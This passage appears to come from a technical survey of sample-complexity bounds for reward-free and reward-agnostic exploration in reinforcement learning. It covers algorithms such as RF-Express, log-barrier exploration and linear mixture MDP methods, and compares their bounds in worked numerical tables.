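The number of episodes follows from a short count. Until the agent stops, E_1 exceeds ε/2, and E_1 is at most a constant times the expected sum of the bonuses along the agent's path. At a given step, a pair that the agent visits N times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, or about 2√N. The SA pairs share K visits over K episodes, so each step contributes at most about √(SAK). One factor of H for the size of the values and another for the number of steps give

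Kε ≤ H² √(βSAK), and hence K ≈ H⁴SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε².

The basic method dates from 1994, when Fiechter proposed a very similar algorithm for finding the best policy under a single reward, with a bound of S²A/((1−γ)⁷ε³). Kaufmann and colleagues noticed that his algorithm already prepares for every reward. They also believe that his bonus was too small because his proof omitted some union bounds.

Their 2020 experiments used a chain of 31 states in which the agent starts in the middle, has 20 steps, and moves the wrong way 10% of the time. Random actions did not reach the ends of the chain. RF-UCRL explored all of it, and its value estimates were nearly as accurate as those of an agent with a simulator. (It worked better in practice without the cap.)

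### Why a bonus of order 1/n is enough

Bonuses in earlier algorithms shrink like 1/√n because the error of an average does. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a bonus that shrinks like 1/n and save a factor of H. Their algorithm, RF-Express, computes

W_h(s, a) = min { H, 15H²β/n_h(s, a) + (1 + 1/H) Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) max over b of W_{h+1}(s′, b) },

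with W_{H+1} = 0, and plays the policy that maximises W. Let W be the largest W_1(s₁, a) in the starting state. The agent stops when

3e√W + W ≤ ε/2, where e ≈ 2.718.

The left-hand side bounds the error in the value of every policy under every reward, so W behaves like the square of an error.

The square comes from the variance argument. For one policy and one reward, Bernstein's inequality gives an error at step h of about σ_h √(β/n_h), where σ_h is the standard deviation of the next state's value. UCBVI estimates σ_h from its data, but an agent without a reward cannot. Ménard and colleagues separate the two factors with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

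expected Σ σ_h √(β/n_h) ≤ √(expected Σ σ_h²) × √(expected Σ β/n_h).

The variance argument bounds the first factor by H for every reward, and the second factor depends only on the counts. The planner therefore finds the policy with the largest possible error by maximising the expected sum of β/n, and the square root is taken of the whole sum instead of at each step.

If all counts equal n, RF-UCRL's bound on the error is about H²√(β/n), while this one is about H√(Hβ/n). With H = 20 it is 4.5 times smaller, so the agent needs a twentieth of the data. The total count confirms this. As in the regret proof for UCBVI, 1/n summed over all visits is about SAH, so the values of W over K episodes sum to about H² × SAH × β. Their average falls below ε² once K reaches

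H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε².

The new bonus also leads the agent to seek rarely tried state-action pairs even when they are harder to reach. Under a 1/√n bonus, a pair tried once earns a bonus ten times as large as a pair tried 100 times, so the planner chooses it if the chance of reaching it is more than 10% of the chance of reaching the other. Under a 1/n bonus, the ratio is 100, so the threshold falls to 1%.

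Relative entropy, a measure of how different two distributions are, also explains the bonus. The relative entropy between whole episodes in the estimated model and in the real environment is the sum of the relative entropies at each step, each of which is at most β/n. RF-Express therefore chooses the policy whose episodes the model might predict worst.

The squared scale makes the planner's accuracy more important. For ε = 0.2, the agent can stop only when W is below about 0.00015, so a planner that may underestimate W by 0.001 could make it stop too early. RF-UCRL stops at 0.1 for the same ε. The planner's accuracy matters little in a finite model, because the backward pass is exact.

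A later algorithm, from *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023), reaches the same rate differently. It first estimates how often each policy visits each state, then chooses a mixture of policies to collect the data.

### Long episodes with the same transitions at every step

In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji study environments where every step uses the same transition table and the total reward is at most 1 per episode. They prove that S²A/ε² episodes are enough, with H appearing only in logarithms.

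Converted to rewards of at most 1 per step, the bound becomes S²AH²/ε². This is a factor of H smaller than the bound for RF-Express, which has to learn H tables. It is also a factor of H smaller than S²AH³/ε², the bound Kaufmann and colleagues had already reached for a single table.

The difficulty came from states that the agent rarely enters but then never leaves. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent has a 10⁻⁵ chance of falling into such a state. It spends about five steps per episode there on average, so 20 episodes yield an average of about 100 visits. But the agent enters the state in only 1% of episodes, so there is about an 82% chance that 20 episodes yield no visits. Algorithms that rely on expected visit counts therefore need many more episodes to be safe. If the total reward is at most 1, however, ignoring the state lowers the expected reward by at most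 0.01.

Zhang, Du and Ji therefore stop counting visits beyond a limit. They divide the state-action pairs into about log₂(H/ε) groups, from the most to the least visited. Group i has a limit Z_i of H/(2^i ε) visits per episode, but never more than H or less than 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the data must satisfy three conditions:

- Every pair in group i, except in the last group, has at least about SH/(2^i ε²) samples.
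- No policy exceeds the limit Z_i with a probability above ε.
- Counting visits only up to the limit, no policy visits group i more than H/2^i times per episode on average.

To collect such data, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each visit to a pair that still lacks samples, up to Z_i times per episode. The planner must track how many of these rewards the agent has collected, which multiplies the number of states by Z_i + 1.

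Once the real reward is given, planning must also respect the limits. Keeping a separate counter for every group would make the model enormous, so truncated planning adds only one state, an absorbing state with zero reward. Each visit to a pair in group i sends the agent there with probability 1/Z_i, so the agent is likely to enter the absorbing state after about Z_i visits to the group.

For a group with a limit below H, this has little effect. The agent makes at most εZ_i counted visits per episode on average, and each ends the episode with probability 1/Z_i, so these visits end at most a fraction ε of episodes. When Z_i equals H, no episode can exceed the limit. The backward pass also takes the visit counts as an input, so the theorem does not cover an arbitrary planner.

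For a single known reward, an algorithm can avoid even a logarithmic dependence on H. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) attributes this result to an earlier algorithm whose sample complexity does not depend on H but grows exponentially with S.

### Why preparing for every reward costs a factor of S

The naive argument for simulators adds a factor of S to the sample bound because it accounts for every pattern of errors across the next states. Accounting for every pattern becomes necessary when someone chooses the reward after exploration, because they can choose one that matches any pattern.

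Jin and colleagues prove this with a small environment. From the starting state, each action leads to one of 2n absorbing states, with probabilities that differ from 1/(2n) by a fraction of at most ε. Suppose, for illustration, that each action slightly favours a random half of these states. If the agent knows that a particular half gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, it only needs to estimate each action's chance of landing in the rewarded half. About 1/ε² tries per action are enough.

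If the reward is revealed only after exploration, any half of the states might be rewarded. To prepare for every case, the agent has to learn which states each action makes more likely, which amounts to about n yes-or-no facts per action. Each action's next-state distribution is so close to uniform that one try provides only about ε² bits of information. The agent therefore needs about n/ε² tries of each action, or nA/ε² in total.

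The proof must also account for the fact that a learner returns policies, not probabilities, so it might choose well without knowing the distributions. Jin and colleagues show that its choices under suitable rewards reveal which of exponentially many candidate distributions is the true one. Fano's inequality, a standard result on identifying one of many possibilities from noisy data, then gives the bound.

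So far, the agent has only had to learn the transitions from one state. The construction gets the second factor of S by placing n copies of this problem at the leaves of a binary tree, all leading to the same 2n absorbing states. The agent knows the tree and can walk to any leaf, but each episode provides a sample from only one. A reward of 1 at a chosen leaf forces a good policy to go there, and since any leaf might be chosen, the agent has to solve all n problems. One factor of S comes from the number of states an action can lead to, and the other, which is the only one in bounds for a single known reward, comes from the number of states where the agent has to choose.

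The absorbing states pay at each of the remaining steps, about H in number. A small mistake at the leaf therefore costs about H times as much, and the agent has to choose there with an accuracy of ε/H. This gives the 2020 lower bound,

S²AH²/ε² episodes, up to a constant.

The bound holds for an algorithm with a failure probability of ½ when A ≥ 2, S ≥ C log₂A, H ≥ C log₂S and ε ≤ min{1/4, H/48}, where C is a constant. It also holds when the transitions are the same at every step, so it matches the converted result of Zhang, Du and Ji up to logarithmic factors.

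The adversary needs an enormous choice of rewards to cause the full cost. For M rewards, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give a lower bound of

SAH³ min{log M, S}/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The full factor of S appears only when M reaches about e^S, which is more than 10⁴³ for 100 states. This bound applies even to a learner that knows all M rewards from the beginning, so a late announcement is not necessary for the extra cost. What matters is that the rewards are numerous enough to test every detail of the transition probabilities.

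### The last factor of H

RF-Express allows a different transition table at each step, and its bound was a factor of H above the 2020 lower bound. Ménard and colleagues expected the lower bound to rise by this factor in that setting. Li, Yan and colleagues later conjectured the same. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved it with a bound of

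S²AH³/ε² episodes, up to a constant.

The new construction adds an action that lets the agent wait at the root of the tree, and gives each leaf a different, independent distribution at every step. The lower bound for regret also used a waiting period. The agent's exit time from the root determines when it reaches a leaf, and so which distribution it samples. It passes through only one leaf per episode. With H/4 possible exit times and n leaves, it faces nH/4 separate learning problems, compared with n in the old construction.

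Each of these problems must be solved because the reward can single it out. The reward is 1 for every step of waiting until a chosen time, 1 for leaving at that time and 1 for reaching a chosen leaf. After that, it takes an arbitrary value in each absorbing state. Leaving at the wrong time or going to the wrong leaf loses at least 1. A policy within ε ≤ 1/5 of optimal must therefore leave at the chosen time with probability at least 1 − ε, and from then on it can fall short of optimal by at most ε/(1−ε), which is at most 1/4. At least three quarters of the episode remain, so the 2020 bound applies to each exit time with almost the same H.

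The theorem requires ε ≤ min{1/5, H/48}, A ≥ 2 and S ≥ C log₂A, again with a failure probability of ½. The last condition is printed as A ≥ C log₂S. This is probably a misprint for H ≥ C log₂S, the condition in the 2020 theorem, because the tree's depth has to fit into an episode.

RF-Express is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors for ε up to 1/5. This result does not cover looser targets, such as a shortfall of 5 in an episode with a total reward of up to 100. The guarantee for RF-Express covers only ε up to 1, so an agent with a looser target would have to use ε = 1.

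### What the rates mean for a small environment

The example below has 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, the largest shortfall the new lower bound covers. Its figures ignore constants and logarithms.

| Task and result | Rate | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward, minimax rate | SAH³/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Every reward, Jin and colleagues, leading term | S²AH⁵/ε² | 8 × 10¹² |
| Every reward, Kaufmann and colleagues | S²AH⁴/ε² | 4 × 10¹¹ |
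| Every reward, Ménard and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Every reward, lower bound of Ridel and Cohen | S²AH³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Every reward, one table for all steps, Zhang, Du and Ji | S²AH²/ε² | 10⁹ |

At a million steps per second, learning for one reward would take just over an hour, and RF-Express would take four to five days. The 2020 algorithm would need about five years for the episodes in its leading term alone. Its second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, is far larger, at 6 × 10¹⁸ episodes. RF-Express has no separate term of this kind.

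By these rates, preparing for every reward takes as many episodes as learning for S rewards one at a time, where S is 100 here. Including the logarithms changes the comparison considerably. The RF-Express bound adds S to log(3SAH/δ), which is about 16 for δ = 0.01, while the single-reward bound contains only the logarithm. If the constants were equal, the ratio would be about 7 instead of 100.

The constants are much too large for the theorems to predict actual running times. With δ = 0.01, the explicit upper bound for RF-Express is about 8 × 10¹⁹ episodes. For the lower bound, the hardest environment that Ridel and Cohen can build from 100 states has 16 leaves and five exit times, or 80 separate problems. At nA/(ε/H)² episodes per problem, the total is only about 10⁸, and the remaining constants in the proof lower it further.

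## Preparing for a limited set of rewards

Few users need a policy for every possible reward. A designer who tunes five weights, each with ten settings, chooses among 100,000 rewards, far fewer than the roughly e^S rewards at which the full factor of S appears. In reward-agnostic exploration, the agent again collects its data without seeing a reward, but then plans only for M rewards fixed independently of the data. With probability at least 1−δ, the resulting policies must be within ε of optimal for all M rewards at once. The designer can therefore try the settings in any order and let each choice depend on earlier results. The guarantee does not cover new rewards she creates by adding a sixth weight after studying the data.

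The numerical example again has 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, and counts omit constants and logarithms unless noted.

### Why the factor of S disappears

A planner uses an estimated row P̂_h(· | s, a) only to average the next step's computed value, V̂_{h+1}. For a fixed reward, V̂_{h+1} depends only on data from later steps. If those data are independent of the row, as they are with a simulator, the error in this average is about σ√(L/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, n is the number of samples, and L = log(SAH/δ).

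When someone can choose the reward after seeing the data, V̂_{h+1} could be the function for which the row's error is largest. The corresponding bound in Ridel and Cohen's paper is larger by a factor of √S, so the same accuracy takes S times as many samples.

With M fixed rewards, each row has to average only M functions accurately. Allowing each reward a failure probability of δ/M keeps the total at δ, by a union bound, and changes L to log(SAHM/δ). In the example with δ = 0.01, L rises from 14.5 for a single reward to 26 for the designer's 100,000, so she needs about 1.8 times as much data. Li and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on reward-agnostic exploration, assume that M is at most polynomial in S, A and H, so log M grows only logarithmically in them.

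Weights on a continuous scale give infinitely many rewards, so this union bound does not cover them directly. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, treats this case for an agent with a simulator and discounting. Preparing for every weighted average of m known rewards takes

SA min{S, log(em)} / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, and no method can do better up to other logarithmic factors. Good policies for the m rewards themselves would not be enough. In an example of Wang's, there is one state, and three actions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on two rewards. The first two actions are each optimal for one reward, but under equal weights they score 0.5 and the third scores 0.6.

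A grid over the weights would make the logarithm grow in proportion to m. Wang instead approximates each weighted average in stages, from coarse to fine. Finer stages involve many more rewards, but the differences in value between successive stages vary less as the stages get finer, and the two effects balance.

### Exploring with a reward of zero

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) introduced UCBZero, the first algorithm for a limited set of rewards. UCBZero runs the model-free method Q-UCB with every reward set to zero. The action values then consist only of exploration bonuses, so the agent favors what it has rarely tried. Once a task arrives, UCBZero replays the recorded episodes through Q-UCB in their original order with the task's rewards, and returns one of the resulting policies at random.

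The bonus is twice as large during exploration as during the replay. This ensures that the error in a task's action values never exceeds the zero-reward action value for the same state, action and episode. The regret bound for Q-UCB therefore limits the errors for all tasks, and UCBZero needs SAH⁵ log M/ε² episodes. This number is linear in S but exceeds the minimax rate for one reward by a factor of H².

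Zhang and colleagues give the agent only sampled rewards for the transitions it recorded, not the reward functions. With enough tasks, some will have misleading samples by chance, so the amount of data required grows with log M without limit. If the agent knows the reward functions when it plans, the growth stops once log M reaches about S.

### Planning pessimistically from a fixed dataset

Li and colleagues removed the extra H² using the theory of offline learning. They took a bound on the error of planning from a given dataset, then designed the exploration to make that bound small.

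The planner in this theory is pessimistic. It works backwards through

Q̂_h(s, a) = max { r_h(s, a) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V̂_{h+1}(s′) − b_h(s, a), 0 },

where the penalty b_h(s, a) is about σ̂√(L/n) + HL/n, capped at H, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of V̂_{h+1} under P̂_h(· | s, a). UCBVI adds a bonus of the same form. An online agent can afford optimism because it will try the overrated action and find out, but an offline learner has no way to correct the mistake.

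At the second of three steps in the two-state example, resting is worth 0.8 and climbing 0.7. Suppose the data contain 100 rests and one successful climb. Ordinary planning estimates the value of climbing as 1 and chooses it. If we set the constants and L to 1 and treat the values at the last step as known, the penalty is 3 for climbing and 0.03 for resting. The pessimistic planner then estimates the value of climbing as 0 and of resting as 0.77, so it chooses to rest.

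Pessimism also simplifies the proof. With high probability, the computed value V̂ is no higher than the true value of the planner's policy π̂. The loss V⋆ − V^π̂ is then at most V⋆ − V̂, which is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the *optimal* policy's path. The data must therefore cover the states that a good policy visits, regardless of where π̂ goes. As with UCBVI's variance bonus, the planner has to compute the penalty during its backward pass, so an arbitrary planning oracle would not work.

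Now suppose that the dataset consists of K episodes from an exploration policy that visits state s and takes action a at step h with probability μ_h(s, a). Let d_h(s, a) be the same probability for the optimal policy. Then n is about Kμ_h(s, a), and the leading part of the loss is

Σ d_h(s, a) σ_h(s, a) / √(K μ_h(s, a)), summing over all states, actions and steps.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the variance argument, this is at most about

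H √(C/K), where C = Σ d_h(s, a)/μ_h(s, a).

The reward affects the coverage ratio C only by determining which policy is optimal. An agent that explores without a reward can therefore aim to keep C small for every policy.

### The log-barrier objective

The best exploration policy for this purpose maximises

Σ log μ_h(s, a)

over all visit frequencies that some policy can produce. Ridel and Cohen call the negative of this sum a log-barrier, because it grows without limit as any frequency approaches zero.

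The bound on C follows from the condition for a maximum. Let μ⋆ be the maximiser and d the visit frequencies of any other policy. Mixing a little of d into μ⋆ changes the objective at the rate Σ (d − μ⋆)/μ⋆. This cannot be positive, or μ⋆ would not be the maximum. Since μ⋆/μ⋆ is 1 for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step,

Σ d_h(s, a)/μ⋆_h(s, a) ≤ SAH for every policy.

Li and colleagues take this fact from a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. No exploration policy can guarantee less, because the coverage ratio of the exploration policy itself is already SAH. With C = SAH, the loss is at most H√(SAH/K), which falls to ε at

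K = SAH³/ε² episodes,

the minimax rate for one known reward.

The guarantee for Jin and colleagues' policy pool bounds the ratio for each state, action and step separately by 2SAH, but here the sum of the ratios over all states, actions and steps is at most SAH.

In practice, the agent has to change the objective slightly, because a single unreachable state would make the objective minus infinity. The agent also doesn't know which visit frequencies are possible until it has learned something about the transitions. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they deal with this second problem.

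### Li and colleagues' step-by-step method

Li and colleagues estimate the visit frequencies one step at a time. Given estimates for step h, the agent finds a mixture of policies that nearly maximises the log-barrier objective at that step, plays N episodes with it, and uses the observed transitions to estimate the frequencies at step h+1. After the last step, it optimises the objective over all steps together and plays K further episodes with the resulting mixture to collect the dataset for pessimistic planning.

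They optimise with the Frank–Wolfe method, which Hazan and colleagues had used to maximise entropy. Each round calls an ordinary planner in the estimated model, here with a reward of about 1/μ_h(s, a). The method takes about SAH log(KH) rounds. In the example, that is around a million calls, which take a few minutes at ten billion multiplications per second.

The theorem requires N to be at least about √(S⁷A⁷H⁹K). Substituting the leading term for K gives S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε. Ridel and Cohen list this as the lower-order term, but the agent needs N episodes for each of H steps, so the term should have another factor of H. The high powers come from estimating how often every policy visits every state. Ridel and Cohen attribute them to the slow convergence of the Frank–Wolfe method, but the Frank–Wolfe rounds in Li and colleagues' algorithm use no new episodes.

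### Ridel and Cohen's single run

Ridel and Cohen get the exploration policy from one continuous run, in which every episode adds to the same visit counts:

1. Before each update, every combination of state, action and step gets an artificial reward of 1/(c + N_h(s, a)), where N_h(s, a) is the number of visits so far and c is about SH².
2. The agent updates its policy by online mirror descent and plays one episode with the new policy.
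3. After T episodes, it returns the average of all the policies it has played.

Online mirror descent is a method for choosing well when the reward keeps changing. Here it operates on a table of visit frequencies, from which one can read off a policy. Each update picks the table that maximises

η × (expected artificial reward) − (distance from the previous table),

where η is a step size and relative entropy measures the distance. The table must also be consistent with some transition model in a confidence set around the estimates. With the artificial rewards above, the agent's total reward over the T episodes falls short of what the best single policy would have earned by at most about SAH, up to logarithms.

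Good coverage follows by comparing two sums. The agent's own total reward is small. A combination pays 1/c on the first visit and less on each later one, which adds up to at most about log T, so the total over all combinations is at most about SAH log T. For any fixed policy with frequencies d, the total is at least

T × Σ d_h(s, a)/(c + N_h(s, a)),

with N_h the final counts, because the rewards only fall as counts grow. The final counts are about Tμ_h(s, a), where μ is the average frequency over the run. Once they exceed c, this expression is roughly Σ d/μ, the coverage ratio. No policy can earn much more than the agent did, so every policy's coverage ratio is at most about SAH, up to logarithms.

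The argument fails for combinations that the agent visits with probability below some threshold ω. Ridel and Cohen show that any policy encounters these with a total probability of at most about ωSAH, which costs at most ωSAH² in value. Setting ω to ε/(SAH²) makes that acceptable. The counts at the threshold reach c after c/ω episodes, so the run takes

SH² × SAH²/ε = S²AH⁴/ε episodes.

This is the new lower-order term. A smaller c would shorten the run, but it would also raise the largest artificial reward, 1/c, which would increase the proof's bound on mirror descent's shortfall.

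### Estimating the model and planning in it

The agent next plays the fixed exploration policy for about SAH³/ε² episodes. Transitions from the same episode depend on one another, which would undermine the argument that each row of P̂_h is independent of V̂_{h+1}. A subsampling method from offline learning fixes this. The algorithm splits the data in half, uses the first half to calculate how many visits to each state the second half almost certainly contains, and keeps exactly that many transitions from the second half. The number kept then doesn't depend on the episodes that supply the transitions.

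The pessimistic planner of Li and colleagues then handles each reward as it arrives. To prepare for every possible reward, the agent can use the same exploration policy, but it has to play S times as many episodes in the estimation step, and the planner has to use larger penalties. The factor of S comes from having to estimate the transitions more accurately, since learning how to reach the states takes the same number of episodes in both cases.

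This method needs far more computation than Li and colleagues' does. An ordinary planner can't perform the mirror descent update, because the update chooses the transition model and the policy together and limits how far both can move. Ridel and Cohen estimate that solving it directly takes about S⁶A³H³ operations. In the example, each of the T updates would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 25 years at ten billion operations per second. An equivalent problem with simpler constraints can be solved faster, but they give no operation count for it.

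### When the optimal rate applies

Both methods' bounds have the optimal leading term, SAH³/ε². According to the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues' bound also has a term of S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε. Ridel and Cohen's instead adds S²AH⁴/ε. The leading term is larger than the added term only when ε is below 1/(S³A³H³) for Li and colleagues' bound and below 1/(SH) for Ridel and Cohen's. In the example, where the total reward in an episode is at most 20, these thresholds are about 10⁻¹³ and 1/2,000.

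The agent would need about 10³³ episodes at the first threshold and about 6 × 10¹³ at the second, which would take 40 years at a million steps per second. Ridel and Cohen's improvement is enormous, but a user who accepts a shortfall of 0.2 is still far outside the range where the bound is optimal.

The table compares the bounds at two targets, leaving out log M.

| Result | Bound, in episodes | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.01 |
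|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SAH⁵/ε² | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 3 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Ridel and Cohen, 2026 | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Ménard and colleagues, every reward | S²AH³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Chen and Zhang, rewards known from the start | SAH³/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |

The entries for Li and colleagues are, if anything, too low, because their theorem also requires KH to be at least N. K must therefore be at least about (SAH)⁷, or 10³⁰ episodes, however loose the target.

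At ε = 0.2, the best known bound for preparing for a limited set of rewards is worse than the bound for preparing for every reward. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 1/H, which is 0.05 here. For larger ε, running RF-Express and ignoring the set has the better proven guarantee, even when the set is small.

"Minimax optimal" is correct here for very small ε. At ε = 0.2, the best upper bound is 100 times the lower bound, and nobody has shown whether the lower bound is too weak or the algorithms are inefficient. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a gap at low accuracy.

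Chen and Zhang's result has no such gap, but their agent knows all M rewards while it explores. In each episode, it draws one reward at random and follows MVP's optimistic policy for it. From time to time, it compares the optimistic value estimates with cautious ones based on fresh data, and raises the probability of drawing the rewards whose estimates still differ most. So having many rewards does not by itself cause the lower-order term. Chen and Zhang list as an open question whether an agent that explores without seeing the rewards can also avoid this term.

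Their experiments suggest that the bounds are very pessimistic for ordinary problems. They tested five algorithms, including Ridel and Cohen's, on random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. With 16 rewards, their own algorithm was the first to bring the average loss on the worst reward down to 0.1, after 2,048 episodes, whereas SAH³/ε² alone is about a million. Going from 4 rewards to 128 raised the number of episodes it needed from about 1,240 to 3,153. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needed fewer episodes at one of the eleven list lengths tested, 96 rewards. However, random environments probably have few hard-to-reach states, which are the states that the lower-order terms account for.

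## Linear models that any planner can use

For a million states, ten actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, the minimax rate for preparing for every reward, S²AH³/ε², is 2 × 10¹⁸ episodes, which would take over a million years at a million steps per second. Since the rate is also a lower bound, no algorithm can do much better unless the environment has more structure. Without such structure, the agent learns nothing about one state by visiting another. If the states are camera images, the agent may never see the same one twice. Every count is then 0 or 1, each estimated row puts all its probability on a single next state, and the exploration bonuses never shrink.

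Theorists therefore describe transitions by d numbers, called features, and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The bounds then depend on d instead of S and A. The agent has the features from the start; learning them is a harder problem.

### Two ways to be linear

In a linear mixture MDP, the features describe a state, an action and a next state together:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ θ_{h,i} φ_i(s, a, s′), summing over i = 1, …, d.

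The agent knows the functions φ_i and has to learn the weights θ_h. Suppose a drone pilot has two simulators, one for calm air and one for wind, and the real weather behaves like a blend of 70% calm and 30% wind. If the calm simulator predicts an average of 10 for some function V of the next state after a certain action, and the windy one predicts 2, the true average is 7.6. An agent that observes this average can solve for the calm simulator's weight, (7.6 − 2)/8 = 0.7, and the same weight applies in every other state.

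In a linear MDP, the features describe only the state and action:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) μ_{h,i}(s′),

and the reward has to be linear in the same features. Suppose an online shop has two types of visitor, and knows that a certain page and offer attract 80% of one type and 20% of the other. It doesn't know where each type clicks next. The shop knows the weights and has to learn the components, whereas the pilot knows the components and has to learn the weights. The pilot has d unknown numbers per step, and the shop has d unknown distributions over all the states.

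In a linear MDP, every policy's action values are linear in φ(s, a), as substituting the two linear formulas into the Bellman equation shows. A planner therefore needs only d coefficients per step, however many states there are. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this linearity to replace the Bellman update with a least-squares problem.

### Keeping the model and discarding the data

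*Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) adds a requirement to reward-free exploration. After exploring, the agent may keep only an estimated model. It then receives a reward and passes both to any planner with error ε_opt. For every reward, the resulting policy must be within about ε + ε_opt of optimal in the real environment. The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues already satisfies this requirement in finite MDPs, where the model is a table.

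The agent learns the weights by regression. For any function V of the next state, define φ_V(s, a) = Σ φ(s, a, s′) V(s′), which is the list of averages that the d components predict. The true average of V is θ_h · φ_V(s, a), so each observed V(s′) is a noisy measurement of a linear function of θ_h. The matrix Λ adds up φ_V φ_Vᵀ over past measurements, plus a small multiple of the identity. The uncertainty about the average of V is then

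β √(φ_V(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_V(s, a)), with β about H√d.

With a single feature, this shrinks like 1/√n, as a count-based bonus does.

With a known reward, the agent would use the value function for V. Without one, it has to allow for every V. Each episode goes as follows:

1. For every state, action and step, the agent finds the function V, with values between 0 and H, whose average is most uncertain. It uses that uncertainty, u_h(s, a), as an exploration reward.
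2. It works backwards through Q_h(s, a) = min { θ̂_h · φ_{V_{h+1}}(s, a) + 2u_h(s, a), H }, where V_{h+1} is the largest Q_{h+1} over the actions. One u_h is the reward. The other is a bonus for optimism, because the model the agent uses to plan its exploration may itself be wrong.
3. It plays the greedy policy. At each pair it visits, it evaluates the most uncertain V at the actual next state and adds the result to the regression.

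After K episodes, the agent replaces the regression estimate θ̂_h with weights θ̃_h that give valid probability distributions everywhere and lie within the confidence region around θ̂_h. It keeps only these weights.

The proof shows that, for every policy and reward, the value in the saved model is off by at most twice the expected sum of the u_h along the policy's path. The three-part decomposition of a planner's loss then gives at most four times the largest such sum, plus ε_opt. This largest sum can only fall as data accumulate, so its final value is no more than its average over the K episodes. At each step, the squared uncertainties (without β) sum to about d over all episodes, just as 1/n sums to about SA in a finite MDP. The uncertainties themselves therefore sum to at most about √(dK). Multiplying by β and by the number of steps gives H²d√K in total, and the average falls below ε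 once K reaches

d²H⁴/ε² episodes.

Since the saved model is accurate for every policy at once, the horizon does not multiply ε_opt.

### Why the probabilities have to be valid

Regression doesn't force its weights to be valid probabilities, and in the drone example it might return 1.5 and −0.5. Suppose that in some state with a reward of 1 per step, calm air keeps the drone there, while wind blows it permanently to a state with no reward. The estimated probability of staying is then 1.5. Over 20 steps, a backward pass computes a value of 1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + …, or about 6,650, although no episode can have a total reward above 20. A planner that caps values at 20 gets a different answer, and one that simulates episodes cannot run, since it cannot draw an event with probability −0.5. The proof relies on the oracle's guarantee that its policy is within ε_opt of the best, which applies only to actual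 MDPs.

The true weights are valid and, with high probability, lie in the confidence region, so the search has a solution. The correction at most doubles the error allowed in the weights. In the example, the nearest valid weights are 1 and 0. When every component is a complete simulator, the agent only has to find the closest nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which is an easy quadratic program even with infinitely many states. For general features and finitely many states, the program has a constraint for every state, action and next state.

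The planner's computation still grows with the number of states, and no general method exists for the problem the oracle must solve when there are infinitely many states.

### The optimal rate and its conditions

The bound d²H⁴/ε² has a spare factor of H, for the familiar reason that it ignores the variance argument. The functions V chosen at successive steps have nothing to do with one another, so nothing prevents all of their variances from being large. Chen and colleagues' second algorithm considers whole scenarios instead, each made up of a policy, a reward and a model from the confidence region. A scenario determines a consistent value function at every step, so the variances along an episode sum to at most about H². The agent plays the policy from the scenario with the largest total uncertainty, and its regression gives less weight to noisier observations. The number of episodes is

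(d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε² + (d^2.5 H² + d²H³)/ε.

Chen and colleagues summarise this as d²H³/ε² when d ≥ H and ε ≤ H/√d. The last term also requires ε to be at most about 1, which is stricter than ε ≤ H/√d when d < H².

They prove a matching lower bound of d²H³/ε² by a reduction from regret. Zhou and colleagues had shown that any learner, even one that knows the reward, has regret of order at least dH√(HK) on some linear mixture MDP. If an algorithm found a good policy in too few episodes, it could follow that policy afterwards and have regret below this bound. Since the lower bound holds even when the reward is known, preparing for every reward in this regime takes no more data than learning for one, up to logarithms, whereas in finite MDPs it takes more by a factor of S.

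The condition d ≥ H is not needed when every step has the same transitions. For that case, *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang, Zhang and Gu, 2023) proves a rate of d²/ε² with the total reward capped at 1, and a matching lower bound. If the cap is H instead, the rate becomes d²H²/ε².

### A hard search inside the exploration phase

Any planner can use the learned model once exploration ends, but exploration requires an optimization that a planning oracle doesn't help with. For each state and action, the agent has to find the most uncertain V, which means maximizing a convex function over a cube. The maximum lies at one of the cube's 2^S corners, where V is 0 or H in every state, and finding it is hard in general.

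Zhang, Zhou and Gu studied the same environments at the same time in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), but their planner also needs the saved matrix Λ and a bonus. Chen and colleagues credit them with a relaxation that measures uncertainty by the sum of the absolute values of d coordinates instead of by Euclidean length. The sum can be √d times as large, which increases the number of episodes by a factor of d, to d³H⁴/ε² for the basic algorithm.

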